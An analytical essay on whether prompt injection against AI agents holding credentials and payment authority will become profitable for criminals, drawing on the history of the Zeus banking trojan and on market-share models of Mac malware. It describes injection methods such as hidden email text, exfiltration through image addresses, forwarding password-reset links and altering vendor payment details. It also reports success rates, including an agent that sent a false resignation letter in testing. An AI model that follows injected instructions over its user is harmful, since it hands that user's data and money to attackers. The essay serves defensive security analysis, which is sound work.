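# How AI agents with credentials, payment authority and autonomy attract attackers

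## What prompt injection is and why an agent's authority matters to attackers

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act as well as answer questions. An agent with access to its user's email and browser can cancel a hotel booking, while a chatbot can only explain how to do it. Companies use agents to read incoming mail, sort support tickets and change software, and individuals use them to shop and manage their calendars. All of this work involves reading text written by strangers, such as web pages, attachments, meeting invitations and comments on bug reports.

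In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they had come from its user. The term prompt injection dates from 2022, and researchers have since demonstrated the attack on most of the well-known assistants. Confirmed criminal use is still rare, but agents are gaining passwords, access to company files and the ability to make payments. Whether this makes them profitable to attack, and how many agents there would have to be for that, is a question of economics as much as computer security.

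Suppose an office manager asks an AI assistant to summarize a caterer's email about Thursday's lunch. Below the menu, the caterer has added a line in white text on a white background, asking any AI that reads the message to praise the soup. The manager does not see the line, but the assistant receives it with the rest of the text and may well report that lunch arrives at noon, two dishes are vegetarian and the soup is excellent. The caterer needed only an email address to do this, and did not have to break into anything or know anything about the manager's software.

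Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", complains that its meaning has drifted. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model out of its own safety rules. A jailbreak mostly embarrasses the company that made the model, while a prompt injection harms the agent's owner. Developers who confuse the two tend to conclude that prompt injection isn't their problem.

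### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Software combines the manager's request and the caterer's email into one sequence of tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes, and the model predicts each next token from that whole sequence. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent that attack by giving the database the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text, whatever it contains. A language model has no separate input for text that it should not treat as instructions. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete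 fix, and OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about the agent in the company's browser, takes the same view.

Developers label each stretch of text with its role (the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the output of a tool) and train the model to rank the roles, so that it can use information in a tool's output without obeying instructions there. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined how several models represent these labels internally. They put the same passages of ordinary web text under each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to recognize the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only from the labels' effects. They then took sentences that real users had written to chatbots and labelled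 them as tool output. In four models with downloadable weights, the classifier still put the probability of user text at 76 to 88%, so the wording had more effect than the label.

The same measure predicted whether an attack would succeed. In 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a secret file while it summarized a web page, the command succeeded 2% of the time when the classifier rated it least like a user's text, and 70% when it rated it most like one. Ye and colleagues tested only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the result may not fully apply to the largest commercial systems. But it fits what testers keep finding, that a model resists the phrasings it saw in training and follows new ones. In another of their experiments, standard injections failed at least 98% of the time on every model but one. When the researchers added text in the style of the model's own reasoning, success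 rose to between 56 and 70%.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes planting an injection from succeeding with it. Each time an agent reads the planted text counts as one exposure. The success rate is the share of exposures in which the agent does what the attacker wants, counting only agents with the authority to do it.

The success rate of prompt injection varies greatly with the setting. VentureBeat cited figures from Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model that newer ones have since replaced. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time; by the 200th attempt the figure was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. A criminal who sends one email to each victim's agent has a chance of success closer to 17.8%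 than 78.6%, and presumably a lower one where safeguards are on. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most known attempts to make ChatGPT leak secrets from a conversation fail. Still, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes most current ways of separating instructions from data as best-effort heuristics. They reduce the success rate but not to zero, and even a low rate can be enough for an attacker who sends millions of messages, if each success is worth something.

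### What the agent's authority adds

What an attacker gains from a successful prompt injection depends on the agent's delegated authority, meaning what it may do with the credentials, permissions or money that its user or employer has given it. The caterer's line earned only a compliment because the assistant could only write summaries. David C's general rule is to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. The same email could come from a thief instead of the caterer.

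If the assistant can read the whole mailbox, an attacker can use the hidden line to request the payroll spreadsheet, but benefits only if the spreadsheet leaves the company. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination he considers dangerous in an agent, which is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Together these allow exfiltration, which means moving data out of an organisation to a place the attacker controls. Even the ability to load an image from the web can be enough, because the image's address can carry stolen text to the server that hosts it. In the few weeks before Willison's essay appeared in June 2025, researchers had reported such attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitLab's Duo chatbot and GitHub's official connector for agents. Vendors usually fixed their products by blocking the route out, since they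 could not stop the model from following instructions. A user who connects tools from several makers can recreate the combination without noticing, and then no single vendor can fix the problem.

A thief who steals an agent's credentials can get into every system where the agent can log in, not just one mailbox. A copied password or access key also works until somebody revokes it, whereas a thief who misuses an account through the agent has to get the agent to comply each time. Access to a mailbox can also give a thief access to other accounts, because mailboxes receive password-reset links. Willison gives the example of an email containing instructions for the assistant to forward those links and delete the originals.

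An agent's authority to pay shortens cash-out, the process of turning stolen access, data or payments into money the attacker can keep. Thieves have long found this the hard part. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (2014), by the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley, explains why stolen bank passwords sold for fractions of a penny on the dollar. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so the thief needs "money mules", people who accept a reversible transfer and pass the money on in a form that can't be reversed, and each mule is good for one or two uses. An agent with a card or a wallet could itself send the money to a payee named in the hidden line, though the thief would still have to hold on to it once the victim complained.

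Payment also falls outside the trifecta, because the agent doesn't need to know any secret and the payment itself sends the money out. OpenAI uses two broader terms that cover theft of both data and money. A source is any way of influencing the agent, and a sink is any capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

An agent without payment authority may still help an attacker steal money. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* (2026), Mayur Sewani of the security firm Forcepoint rates a browser AI that can only summarize as low-risk. But *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) gives an example from the security company Barracuda in which a hidden block in an invoice email told the summarizing assistant to add a change of the vendor's payment details as a priority task.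 An employee who trusted that summary could make the change, using authority the assistant lacked.

An agent's credentials and other access are more useful to attackers when it can act without approval. OpenAI's browser agent is supposed to ask for confirmation before it completes a purchase or sends an email, so a manager who reads the request can stop it from emailing out a payroll file. OpenAI has demonstrated the kind of action this check is meant to prevent. Its testing system placed a malicious email in a user's inbox, and when the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead.

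Approval takes the user's time, though, so vendors have reason to ask for it less often. In 2026, as Willison noted, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several plans of its coding agent, Claude Code, letting the agent take more steps without asking. An event-triggered agent, which starts when an email, ticket or form arrives, has no user present to approve its actions.

A company can limit an agent's authority. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service clerk who can issue refunds. The clerk's employer expects some customers to lie, so its software caps the refunds. David C relays a stricter rule, that an agent reading someone's message should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant under that rule would be of little use for acting on mail from outside the company, which is often why a company wants one.

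### The adoption argument

In April 2026, Google's security team said it expected indirect prompt injection attempts to grow in scale and sophistication. The technique used to offer criminals a poor return because it was exotic and difficult, and a compromised AI system often could not carry out the malicious action reliably. Google sees this changing because more capable agents are more valuable targets, and attackers have begun to automate their operations with agents, which lowers the cost of an attack. However, the team's search of the public web suggested that attackers had not yet put published research to use at scale.

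OpenAI's testing somewhat supports the point about cost. The system that produced the resignation letter is a language model that learns by trial and error, and it has found injections that steer an agent through tens or even hundreds of steps. But it could rehearse each attempt in a simulator and read the target's private reasoning. Outsiders lack the same access, so its results are weak evidence of what a criminal would have to spend.

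In *Notes from Underground* (July 2026), Proofpoint, which sells email security, suggests that attackers have too little incentive to change their methods on a large scale while targeting people remains so effective, though it calls this speculation. It expects more attackers to turn to agents as applications become more developed, and it already sees tools for this on sale in criminal forums.

Google's reasoning implies that attacks on agents should spread once they bring in more than they cost, while Proofpoint's implies that they must also compete with phishing, which already works. The Barracuda research suggests that attackers don't have to choose between targeting people and targeting agents. In a campaign the company described in October 2026, one email carried both a password-protected attachment to lure the human reader and hidden text that could make the reader's assistant present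 the message as legitimate or urgent. The hidden text must have added very little to the cost of the message. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

An industrialized campaign here means an attack run repeatedly for profit, with reusable tools, against many victims. Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), describes the cost structure that makes this possible. A scalable attack costs almost the same no matter how many people it reaches, while a targeted attack takes work for every victim. Laboratory demonstrations, website pranks and single thefts, however large, do not meet the definition. A toolkit on sale meets it only when buyers use it on many victims and make a profit.

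Discussions of the threat often fail to distinguish between whether agents are vulnerable, whether attackers are interested in them, and whether attack campaigns are profitable. Nobody seriously disputes that agents are vulnerable. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days. Attackers' interest is harder to measure, but the forum tools and the Barracuda email are signs of it.

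A feasible attack is not necessarily profitable. By Herley's test, the average gain across all attempts, including failures, has to exceed the average cost, which includes finding victims and cashing out. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Dinei Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of a bank account that opens to anyone who knows the name of the owner's dog. This attack works occasionally, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the names are worth. Scale does not guarantee a large income either. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million.

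The adoption of agents affects what an attacker can expect to earn from a campaign against them through target density, the share of targets reached that are both worth attacking and possible to attack. A hidden request for the payroll file earns the attacker nothing if no agent reads the mailbox, or if the agent that reads it cannot send the file out. Google, Proofpoint and Barracuda report attempts, tools and messages, but no attacker earnings, and Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler l'IA d'entreprise* (2026) reported a handful of attested victims as of May.

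## Banking trojans after the spread of online and mobile banking

Online banking is a useful precedent for AI agents because it let users move money by logging in on millions of ordinary computers, and because surveys recorded how fast it spread. Criminals responded with banking trojans, malicious programs that hide inside something the victim installs and steal through the victim's own online account. The best known, Zeus, was discovered in 2007.

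### How long the crime took to arrive

The Pew Research Center's American survey figures appear in the Los Angeles Times' *Online Banking Grows in Popularity*, Pew's own *Online Banking 2005* and Fox's *51% of U.S. Adults Bank Online* (2013). British figures appear in the Office for National Statistics' (ONS) *Internet access* (2020) and Retail Banker International's *Over half Britons use online banking services says ONS data* (2014). Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus sees sharp rise in online banking* (2025) gives Eurostat's figures for the EU. Some of these surveys count all adults, while others count only internet users and so produce higher percentages.

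| Year | Share using online banking | Source | Banking malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | US: 17% of people surveyed | Los Angeles Times | |
| 2002 | US: 32% of people surveyed | Los Angeles Times | |
| 2004 | US: 25% of adults, 44% of internet users | Pew Research Center | |
| 2005 | | | Development of Zeus begins |
| 2007 | Great Britain: 30% of adults | ONS | Zeus comes to light |
| 2010 | US: 46% of adults | Fox | FBI announces arrests over Zeus thefts; Zitmo appears on phones |
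| 2011 | US, by phone: 18% of cell phone owners | Fox | Zeus source code leaks |
| 2013 | US: 51% of adults; by phone, 35% of cell phone owners | Fox | Svpeng appears on Android phones |
| 2014 | Great Britain: 53% of adults; EU: 56% of internet users | Retail Banker International; Cyprus Mail | |
| 2020 | Great Britain: 76% of adults | ONS | |
| 2024 | EU: 72.4% of internet users | Cyprus Mail | |

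Hutchings and Clayton, of the University of Cambridge, date the start of Zeus's development to 2005 and its wide use to between 2007 and about 2012. Zeus therefore surfaced about two and a half years after Pew found a quarter of American adults banking online. Large-scale theft took longer to show up in official figures. Krebs on Security's *Ukraine Detains 5 Individuals Tied to $70 Million in eBanking Heists* (2010) reported the FBI's totals for its biggest Zeus investigation, which cover the 18 months to autumn 2010. That puts large-scale theft four to six years after Pew's finding.

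The lag depends heavily on the starting date. Zeus was already past its peak in 2013, when Pew first found half of American adults banking online. Online bank fraud also began before Zeus. A study published in 2007 sampled 1,695 phishing sites, of which 399 imitated PayPal.

Home internet connections and criminals' tools also changed over the same years. Pew Charitable Trusts' *The State of Online Banking 2005* (2005) notes that online banking spread together with broadband, so more home computers stayed connected all day. Criminals also no longer had to write their own software. *Why Them?* (Tajalizadehkhoob, Asghari and colleagues, 2014), a study of Zeus's targets, describes Zeus as a ready-made kit for building and running a network of infected computers, which buyers could use without deep technical knowledge. A rival kit, SpyEye, followed at the end of 2009. Adoption, broadband and kits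 all arrived within about five years, so it is impossible to tell from the dates alone how much of the crime adoption caused.

Attacks on phones began with hardly any delay. Zitmo, short for "Zeus in the mobile", appeared in 2010, before Pew found that even a fifth of American cell phone owners banked by phone. Its makers wanted the security codes that banks texted to people who banked on a computer. This made a phone worth attacking for what it could authorize, even if its owner didn't use it for banking.

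### Inside the customer's own session

Zeus attaches itself to the browser on an infected computer, records what the customer types and sends it to a server the criminal controls. It also steals cookies, the small files a bank's website uses to recognize a browser that has already logged in. The criminal can use these cookies later from another computer. Zeus can also act while the customer is still on the bank's site, a technique known as man-in-the-browser.

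The criminal directs Zeus with a configuration file, which the infected computer downloads and periodically replaces. Each entry specifies a page on a bank's website, code to insert and where to insert it. Zeus alters the bank's genuine page after it arrives. Some of the inserted code adds a box to the login page that asks for a PIN or card number the bank would never request. Other code makes a transfer in the background and shows the customer a false balance. eWeek's *FBI Charges 37 in Zeus-Related Bank Heist* describes a variant that displayed an image of the account statement, so that customers did not see the money leaving until it was too late.

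When a banking trojan makes a transfer during a customer's logged-in session, the bank sees a payment from the customer's usual computer after a correct login. An attacker who hijacks a logged-in agent has the same advantage. If an assistant has its user's bank open in a browser and follows an injected instruction to pay a new supplier, the payment comes from the user's own session, and the attacker never needs the password.

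But an attacker has much less control over an agent than over a computer infected with Zeus. Zeus runs the criminal's code every time, while an agent may ignore an injected instruction, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in most single attempts. Zeus can also falsify the page where the customer would notice the theft. An injection might get the agent to omit the payment from its report, but the user can still see it on the bank's site.

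### Which banks Zeus attacked

The configuration files name the pages to alter, so they show which banks the criminals had chosen. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues obtained 144,625 suspected configuration files from Fox-IT, a Dutch security firm. Fox-IT had collected them between 2009 and early 2013 using honeypots, which are decoy computers that attract malware. Many of the files were corrupt, impossible to decrypt or not configuration files. The 10,673 usable files contained instructions for 2,412 web domains, and about three quarters of the domains that the researchers could classify belonged to financial companies.

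The researchers counted how many botnets (networks of infected computers under one controller) targeted each domain in each week, using encryption keys to tell the botnets apart. A simple count of how often each bank appeared would have been misleading, because some criminals updated their files daily and others rarely. By the researchers' measure, 15% of the domains drew 90% of the attacks. Criminals attacked 88 domains in all 216 weeks, and 1,108 domains for four weeks or less. The researchers think the short attacks were mostly trial and error.

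Only 175 of around 6,500 American banks appeared as targets, but these included 48 of the 50 largest. The other two offered online banking through an outside provider whose site was also under attack. Among those 50, the average number of botnets attacking a bank each week ranged from less than one to 20, and deposits accounted for only about a quarter of the variation (adjusted R² of 0.25). Worldwide, busier financial sites tended to stay under attack longer, but the relationship was weak (rank correlation of 0.19).

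Size therefore worked as a threshold, above which other factors mattered more. If a bank has many customers, criminals can spread the work of writing code for its website over more thefts, and more of the infected computers will belong to its customers. The researchers did not have the data to test what the other factors were, but they suggest that European banks were attractive because many processed transfers almost immediately, whereas some American banks did not offer online transfers to other banks. Their honeypots were mostly in Western countries, so the sample may also miss attacks elsewhere, particularly in Asia.

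*Zeus Financial Crime Malware targets Credit Unions and smaller banks* (garwarner, 2014) reported that criminals had begun to target smaller financial institutions, which were worth attacking as a group when many of them ran on the same company's platform. The same could happen with agents. If thousands of small firms use one assistant with the same connections to mail and files, no single firm would have to be worth attacking on its own.

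The study found that attacks did not increase when the tools became cheaper. Criminals targeted about 600 domains a month throughout the period, trying new ones and dropping others. The Zeus source code leaked in May 2011, so anyone could get for free what had previously cost money. Several security firms predicted a surge, but the number of new botnets fell from 48 a month to 33. Writing code for each bank wasn't much of an obstacle either, since criminals copied it freely. The average piece of inserted code appeared 27 times, and only about 1% of the code appeared just once.

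Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues conclude that a later step was limiting attacks, probably the recruitment of people to receive the money. There are other possible explanations. In *Configuring Zeus*, Hutchings and Clayton studied four years of posts on criminal forums. They found people sharing, selling, trading and stealing configuration files, and offering Zeus by subscription. This fits with the copying, but they also point out that a configuration file is not trivial to create, so skill may still have been scarce. Some criminals may also have moved to newer trojans, few of which were in the Fox-IT data. Dell SecureWorks, which tracked Zeus alongside successors such as IceIX and Citadel, found attackers targeting more than 900 financial institutions in 2013, and reported an increase in attacks in the Middle East, Africa and Asia.

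### Getting the money out

A thief with a working password still has to move the money somewhere the bank cannot recover it. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) shows why this is hard by considering a dishonest customer. The US rule Regulation E limits a consumer's liability for fraudulent electronic transfers to $50, and most banks refund the whole loss. If a password were enough to send money irreversibly to an untraceable account, any customer could send her savings to herself, report a theft and collect a refund. A bank that promises refunds must therefore be able to reverse any transfer that needs only a password. For payments it can't reverse, the bank requires more, such as identification shown in person, or a card and PIN at a machine with a camera.

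Because banks can reverse fraudulent transfers, thieves use money mules, whom they often recruit with offers of work from home. In Florêncio and Herley's example, the thief sends $9,000 from the victim's account to a mule. The mule keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 to the thief through a service such as Western Union, signing for a payment that nobody can reverse. Once the victim complains, the bank refunds her and takes the $9,000 back from the mule's account. The mule has lost the $8,100 that the thief gained. If the mule can't pay, a bank is left with the debt.

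Stolen passwords were far more plentiful than mules. One botnet, Torpig, collected 8,310 bank logins in ten days, a rate of about 300,000 a year. The journalist Brian Krebs interviewed more than 150 mules and reported that each was worth slightly less than $10,000 to a gang. Cisco, the network equipment company, thought there might be as many as 10,000 stolen logins for every available mule. If that is roughly right, a defense that stopped 90% of password theft would still leave 1,000 logins per mule, and the thieves might earn as much as before. Similarly, a tenfold reduction in the success rate of prompt injection might not reduce theft much if thieves are limited by their ability to cash out.

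Stealing from one account in small amounts does not reliably avoid detection. A thief who wants $10,000 in transfers of $10 needs 1,000 of them to pass unnoticed. If the chance of detecting each one is p, the chance that all succeed is (1 − p)^1000, which is above one half only if p is below about 0.07%. But a campaign that took $10 once from each of a thousand agents would not fail completely if one owner noticed.

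The best-known figures for completed and attempted theft come from Operation Trident Breach, the FBI's investigation of a gang that used specialized versions of Zeus, mainly against small and mid-sized American businesses. According to Krebs on Security, the gang tried to steal $220 million and got $70 million, so about two thirds of the money either never left the victims' accounts or was returned. Sources differ on whether these totals cover this gang alone or all 390 similar cases the FBI had opened over two years. Route Fifty's *FBI shares lessons of Zeus botnet ring takedown* (2011) reports 92 people charged and 39 arrests, including those of the five suspected leaders in Ukraine.

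At slightly under $10,000 per mule, moving $70 million would have taken more than 7,000 mules, but the gang seems to have needed fewer. eWeek's *Ukraine Police Arrest 5 over $70M Zeus Trojan Bank Scheme* reports that the gang used foreigners on student visas who opened accounts under fake names. Florêncio and Herley had thought such accounts too costly and risky to use at scale, because opening one meant appearing in person with identification, and banks quickly froze any account that received stolen money. Trident Breach suggests that an organized gang could use them at scale, though the arrests suggest that Florêncio and Herley were right about the risk.

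Florêncio and Herley limit their argument to American consumers. *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (jabenninghoff, 2012) relays Krebs's objection that the main victims are small and mid-sized businesses, which Regulation E does not protect. Banks often recovered money for these businesses. In five cases that Krebs documented and Florêncio and Herley cite, thieves took about $5 million and the banks blocked or reversed about $4 million. But these were cases that came to a journalist's attention, and the Trident Breach figures imply that a larger share of the money was lost.

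Florêncio and Herley estimate that this market could be worth $125 million a year if thieves robbed 1% of America's 1.25 million businesses with 10 to 1,000 employees each year and took $10,000 from each. The Trident Breach total was around $47 million a year, which makes their guess look reasonable. *GameOver Zeus Badguys And Backends* attributes an estimated $100 million in losses to the group behind a later version of Zeus, which specialized in company accounts, so a single group could take a large share. This matters for agents because many with access to valuable data and payments work for companies.

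Some banks exploited the shortage of mules. The security architect of one multinational bank told Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues that the bank had begun letting each fraudulent transfer it detected continue until it had identified the mule. It then ended the attack, so that the thieves kept losing mules without learning their chances of success.

### Security codes and the move to phones

Banks also made stolen passwords harder to use by asking for a second factor, such as a one-time code. A code at login does little against Zeus, which works inside the open session after the customer has entered the code. Confirming each transaction is more effective. The bank sends the payee and the amount to the customer's phone, with a code that approves only that payment. Because the infected computer can falsify its own screen but can't control the phone, a customer who reads the message can see that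 something is wrong.

Attackers then had to infect the phone too. Zitmo displayed a prompt on the infected computer for the customer to install a fake security app, which forwarded the bank's messages to the thief. Svpeng, an Android trojan from 2013, stole directly from people who banked on their phones. Once customers banked on the same phone that received the codes, a single trojan could both make a transfer and approve it. The same weakness arises when an agent can both make payments and read the mailbox where the bank sends its codes.

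According to *An Android trojan in fake short-drama apps and online banking theft* (2026), police in Taiwan received more than 100 reports of unexplained transfers between September and November 21, 2026, with losses of over NT$17.42 million, or about NT$170,000 per report. They found a fake video app on some victims' phones. The app asks the user to set up a VPN connection, which the police say is meant to block the phone's security checks, and installs a second, invisible program. The user then sees repeated requests to turn on Android's Accessibility permission, which lets an app read the screen and press buttons to help people with disabilities. With that permission, the trojan can operate the phone remotely, record passwords, and read and delete text messages.

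The security firm Kaspersky recorded 56% more attacks with Android banking trojans in 2025 than in 2024, according to Profit's *Android Trojan banking malware attacks rise 56% in 2025* (2026). The number of different installation files rose by 271%, to 255,090. Kaspersky found 162,275 more in the first quarter of 2026 (*IT threat evolution in Q1 2026. Mobile statistics*) and 93,574 in the second, as many in half a year as in all of 2025. The number of attacks is a better guide to how common the trojans are, because criminals can generate many versions of one trojan to avoid detection, but it covers only phones with Kaspersky's software. Growth in online banking can't explain much of the rise, since the share of EU internet users who bank online took ten years to rise from 56% to 72.4%.

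AI may explain some of it by making attacks easier to prepare. RemControl, which uses the Accessibility permission in the same way, targets banks in Europe, the Middle East and Canada. Group-IB's *RemControl* (2026) reports that AI built the fake screens the trojan uses to collect PINs. Another new trojan, Rokarolla, targets 217 banking apps (Constantin, 2026, *A new Android trojan called Rokarolla targets 217 banking apps*). If AI can produce convincing screens for any bank, smaller banks should become worth attacking.

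Criminals also use AI to choose their victims. The Hacker News' *Android Malware Targets 182 Banks and Uses AI to Find Victims* (2026) describes Godfather Tech, a trojan that profiles infected phones to find the owners with the most money. Florêncio and Herley had predicted in 2011 that thieves with more stolen passwords than money mules would empty only the most promising accounts. The existence of such a tool suggests that thieves are still limited by the difficulty of getting money out, or at least by the labor of emptying each account.

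### What changes when the target is an agent

A banking trojan must first get onto the victim's device. The victims in Taiwan had to download an app from outside the official store, agree to a VPN connection and change a permission, and anyone who stopped along the way was safe. Official stores are not an easy alternative for criminals. Zscaler's *CXO Monthly Roundup* (2026) reports that the Anatsa banking trojan got into Google Play disguised as a document reader but had just over 1,000 downloads before its removal. On desktop computers, ADGM's *Threat Intelligence Newsletter* (2026) describes a campaign in Spain and Portugal that led each victim from a PDF to a web page to a script before the Ousaban trojan could start watching for visits to a bank's website.

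Every agent that reads a prompt injection is exposed to it, whereas a banking trojan reaches only the people whom criminals have tricked into installing it. Other things being equal, attacks on agents could therefore become profitable at a lower level of adoption than online banking had reached when Zeus appeared.

Infecting a computer with Zeus gave criminals a great deal in return for the effort. The trojan stayed on the computer, fetched new instructions and could wait weeks for the customer to log in. An instruction injected into an agent's input usually gets one chance, when the agent happens to read it, and works only if the agent has the necessary access at that moment. Injected instructions are also easier to block. A bank could not remove Zeus from its customers' computers, but a company that runs an agent as an online service can change the model or block a tool for all its users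 at once.

The history of banking trojans supports the idea that criminals need a minimum number of worthwhile targets before they will build tools for them, but gives little support to the idea that attacks keep growing in step with adoption. Zeus's largest targets did not attract the most attacks, and attacks did not surge when its source code became free. The difficulty of keeping stolen money probably limited Zeus. It would also limit attacks on agents wherever a victim or a bank can reverse the payment, but would matter less where payments are final.

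The survey percentages themselves do not apply to agents. Each of the 53 million Americans who banked online in 2004 had an account a thief could try to steal from. Among 53 million agents, far fewer would be worth attacking if most could only read and summarize.

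## Windows, Mac and Android: market share and attackers' choice of platform

The banking malware Zeus ran only on Windows, although Mac owners had bank accounts too. The usual explanation was that there were too few Macs to be worth the effort. In *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)* (2008), Adam O'Donnell, then at the email security company Cloudmark, made this explanation testable by calculating what share of the world's computers would have to be Macs before criminals did better by attacking them. Criminals face a similar choice with AI agents, because they can already profit from phishing people.

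### O'Donnell's model

Suppose a criminal can reach 100 computers, 89 running Windows and 11 Macs. All the Windows computers have antivirus software that stops 80% of attacks, and none of the Macs have any. Windows malware would infect about 18 computers (20% of 89), while Mac malware would infect all 11. If every infected computer is worth the same, Windows is the better target. With 83 Windows computers and 17 Macs, Windows malware would infect 16.6 and Mac malware 17, so Macs would be the slightly better target.

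If m is the Macs' share of all computers and p is the share of Windows attacks that antivirus software stops, attacking Macs pays better when

m > (1 − m)(1 − p)

This gives a threshold of (1 − p)/(2 − p), which is one sixth when p is 0.8. WeLiveSecurity's *Mac Musings* (2009) quotes the same figure from the paper. Apple's market share was well below this threshold, at 8.1% in the third quarter of 2007 and 6.1% in the fourth, according to InternetNews' *Malware Threatens Mac Users* (2008).

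In July 2008 O'Donnell presented the model at a workshop as a game in which attackers choose which platform to attack and users choose which platform to protect. The attackers' payoffs below come from a summary of the talk in ;login:, the magazine of the computing association USENIX, and are written here in terms of the Macs' share. The value of one infected computer to the attacker is v.

| | Users protect Windows | Users protect Macs |
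|---|---|---|
| Attack Windows | (1 − m)(1 − p)v | (1 − m)v |
| Attack Macs | mv | m(1 − p)v |

While the Macs' share is below the threshold, attacking Windows is more profitable whichever platform users protect, so users' best choice is to protect Windows. Above the threshold, attackers do better to target whichever platform users leave unprotected. Criminals therefore have no reason to abandon Windows altogether once Macs pass the threshold. The game treats all users as one player who can protect only one platform, whereas in reality each owner decides separately.

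The threshold depends heavily on how good the antivirus software is:

| Windows attacks stopped | Mac share at which attacking Macs pays better |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33% |
| 75% | 20% |
| 80% | 16.7% |
| 90% | 9.1% |
| 93% | 6.5% |
| 99.7% | 0.3% |

Computerwoche's *Mac malware goes from game to serious* puts O'Donnell's market-share threshold at about 6% when antivirus software stops 90% of attacks, but his formula gives 9.1%.

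### Flashback arrives early

In April 2012 the Flashback trojan infected around 700,000 Macs. Macs then had a market share of about 11%, according to ;login:'s *Musings* (2012), a column by the magazine's editor, Rik Farrow. The Conversation's *Think your Mac's beyond malware attack* puts the number of infections at more than 650,000. O'Donnell's original estimate implied that criminals would wait until the Mac's market share was one and a half times as large.

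Flashback used a flaw in Java, software that let web pages run small programs. Oracle, which owns Java, had already fixed the flaw, but Apple distributed its own version and took another 48 days to fix it. Farrow describes an infected page that offered a fake update for Adobe's Flash player. When the user started the fake update, it escaped the restrictions that Java places on web pages, downloaded the trojan and set it to run at every login, all without needing the administrator's password.

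Flashback infected Macs on a very large scale, and its operators tried to earn money by redirecting users' clicks so that advertisers would pay them. The security company Symantec concluded in 2012 that the operators had apparently failed to collect, because advertising networks check who they are paying.

O'Donnell did not think Flashback's makers had acted irrationally. He told Andy Greenberg of Forbes that antivirus software had become better than he had assumed. In a March 2012 test of 300,000 malware samples, the weakest product detected 93.1% and the best 99.7%. Greenberg put 93% into the formula and got a market-share threshold of 6.5%, which Apple had passed years before.

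This makes the prediction consistent with Flashback having happened, but not with its timing. If antivirus software stops 80% of attacks, Flashback came too early, and if it stops 93%, Flashback came several years too late. The best product's score would put the threshold at a 0.3% market share, so Macs should have been the better target for nearly their whole history. The threshold is 11% if antivirus software stops about 88% of attacks, but there is no independent reason to choose that figure. The test may also have overstated protection, since O'Donnell's 80% referred to new variants of malware, which are probably harder to detect than samples in a test collection.

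The number of malicious programs for Macs did not jump at any particular market share either. Kaspersky's count, as Greenberg reported it, rose steadily from almost none in 2003 to around 250 in April 2012. Such counts may miss many programs. Farrow notes that a Symantec researcher had data from millions of Windows computers, but that there was little comparable information about Macs, partly because so few of them ran antivirus software. Few people would have noticed if criminals had been attacking Macs on a modest scale.

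Market share is also a poor guide to which platform attackers choose when they are not after money. David Harley of the security firm ESET wrote in WeLiveSecurity that virus writers had targeted Macs more before Apple introduced the OS X operating system in 2001, even though Macs were then a niche product. Most of those virus writers were hobbyists. SabPub, another Mac trojan from 2012, was a tool for spying on selected people, and spies attack whatever computer their target uses.

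### The cost of switching and the value of a Mac

O'Donnell admitted to Greenberg that the model leaves out the cost of learning to attack a new platform. In Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack*, a researcher at a Finnish antivirus company estimates that breaking into a Mac takes about as much effort as breaking into a Windows computer. But criminals would have to learn new skills and buy new malware, which could cost hundreds or thousands of dollars.

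This fixed cost raises the threshold. Suppose that Mac malware costs $1,000, an infected computer earns 43 cents and antivirus software stops 80% of Windows attacks. With a Mac share of 17%, just above the original threshold, attacking Macs earns so little more than attacking Windows that the criminal would have to reach about 580,000 computers to recover the $1,000. With a share of 25%, about 23,000 would be enough. A criminal who already has working Windows malware should therefore wait until the Mac share is well above the original threshold, which makes Flashback's early arrival harder to explain.

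Criminals had begun to reduce this cost by 2011, when a kit for building Mac trojans, the Weyland-Yutani Bot, went on sale. The Danish security firm CSIS said it was the first such kit for Macs. O'Donnell told Computerwoche that people were "testing the waters". A year later, two security specialists told Farrow that there was an active underground market in Mac malware, though neither would say so publicly.

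eWeek's *Infected Mac Computers Worth 43 Cents in Cyber-underworld* (2009) reports that a website offered 43 cents to anyone who got a Mac user to install a fake video player. Herley's later work on cybercrime and scale cites prices of $100 to $180 per thousand infected machines in developed countries, or 10 to 18 cents each. If those were mostly Windows computers, an infected Mac sold for 2.4 to 4.3 times as much.

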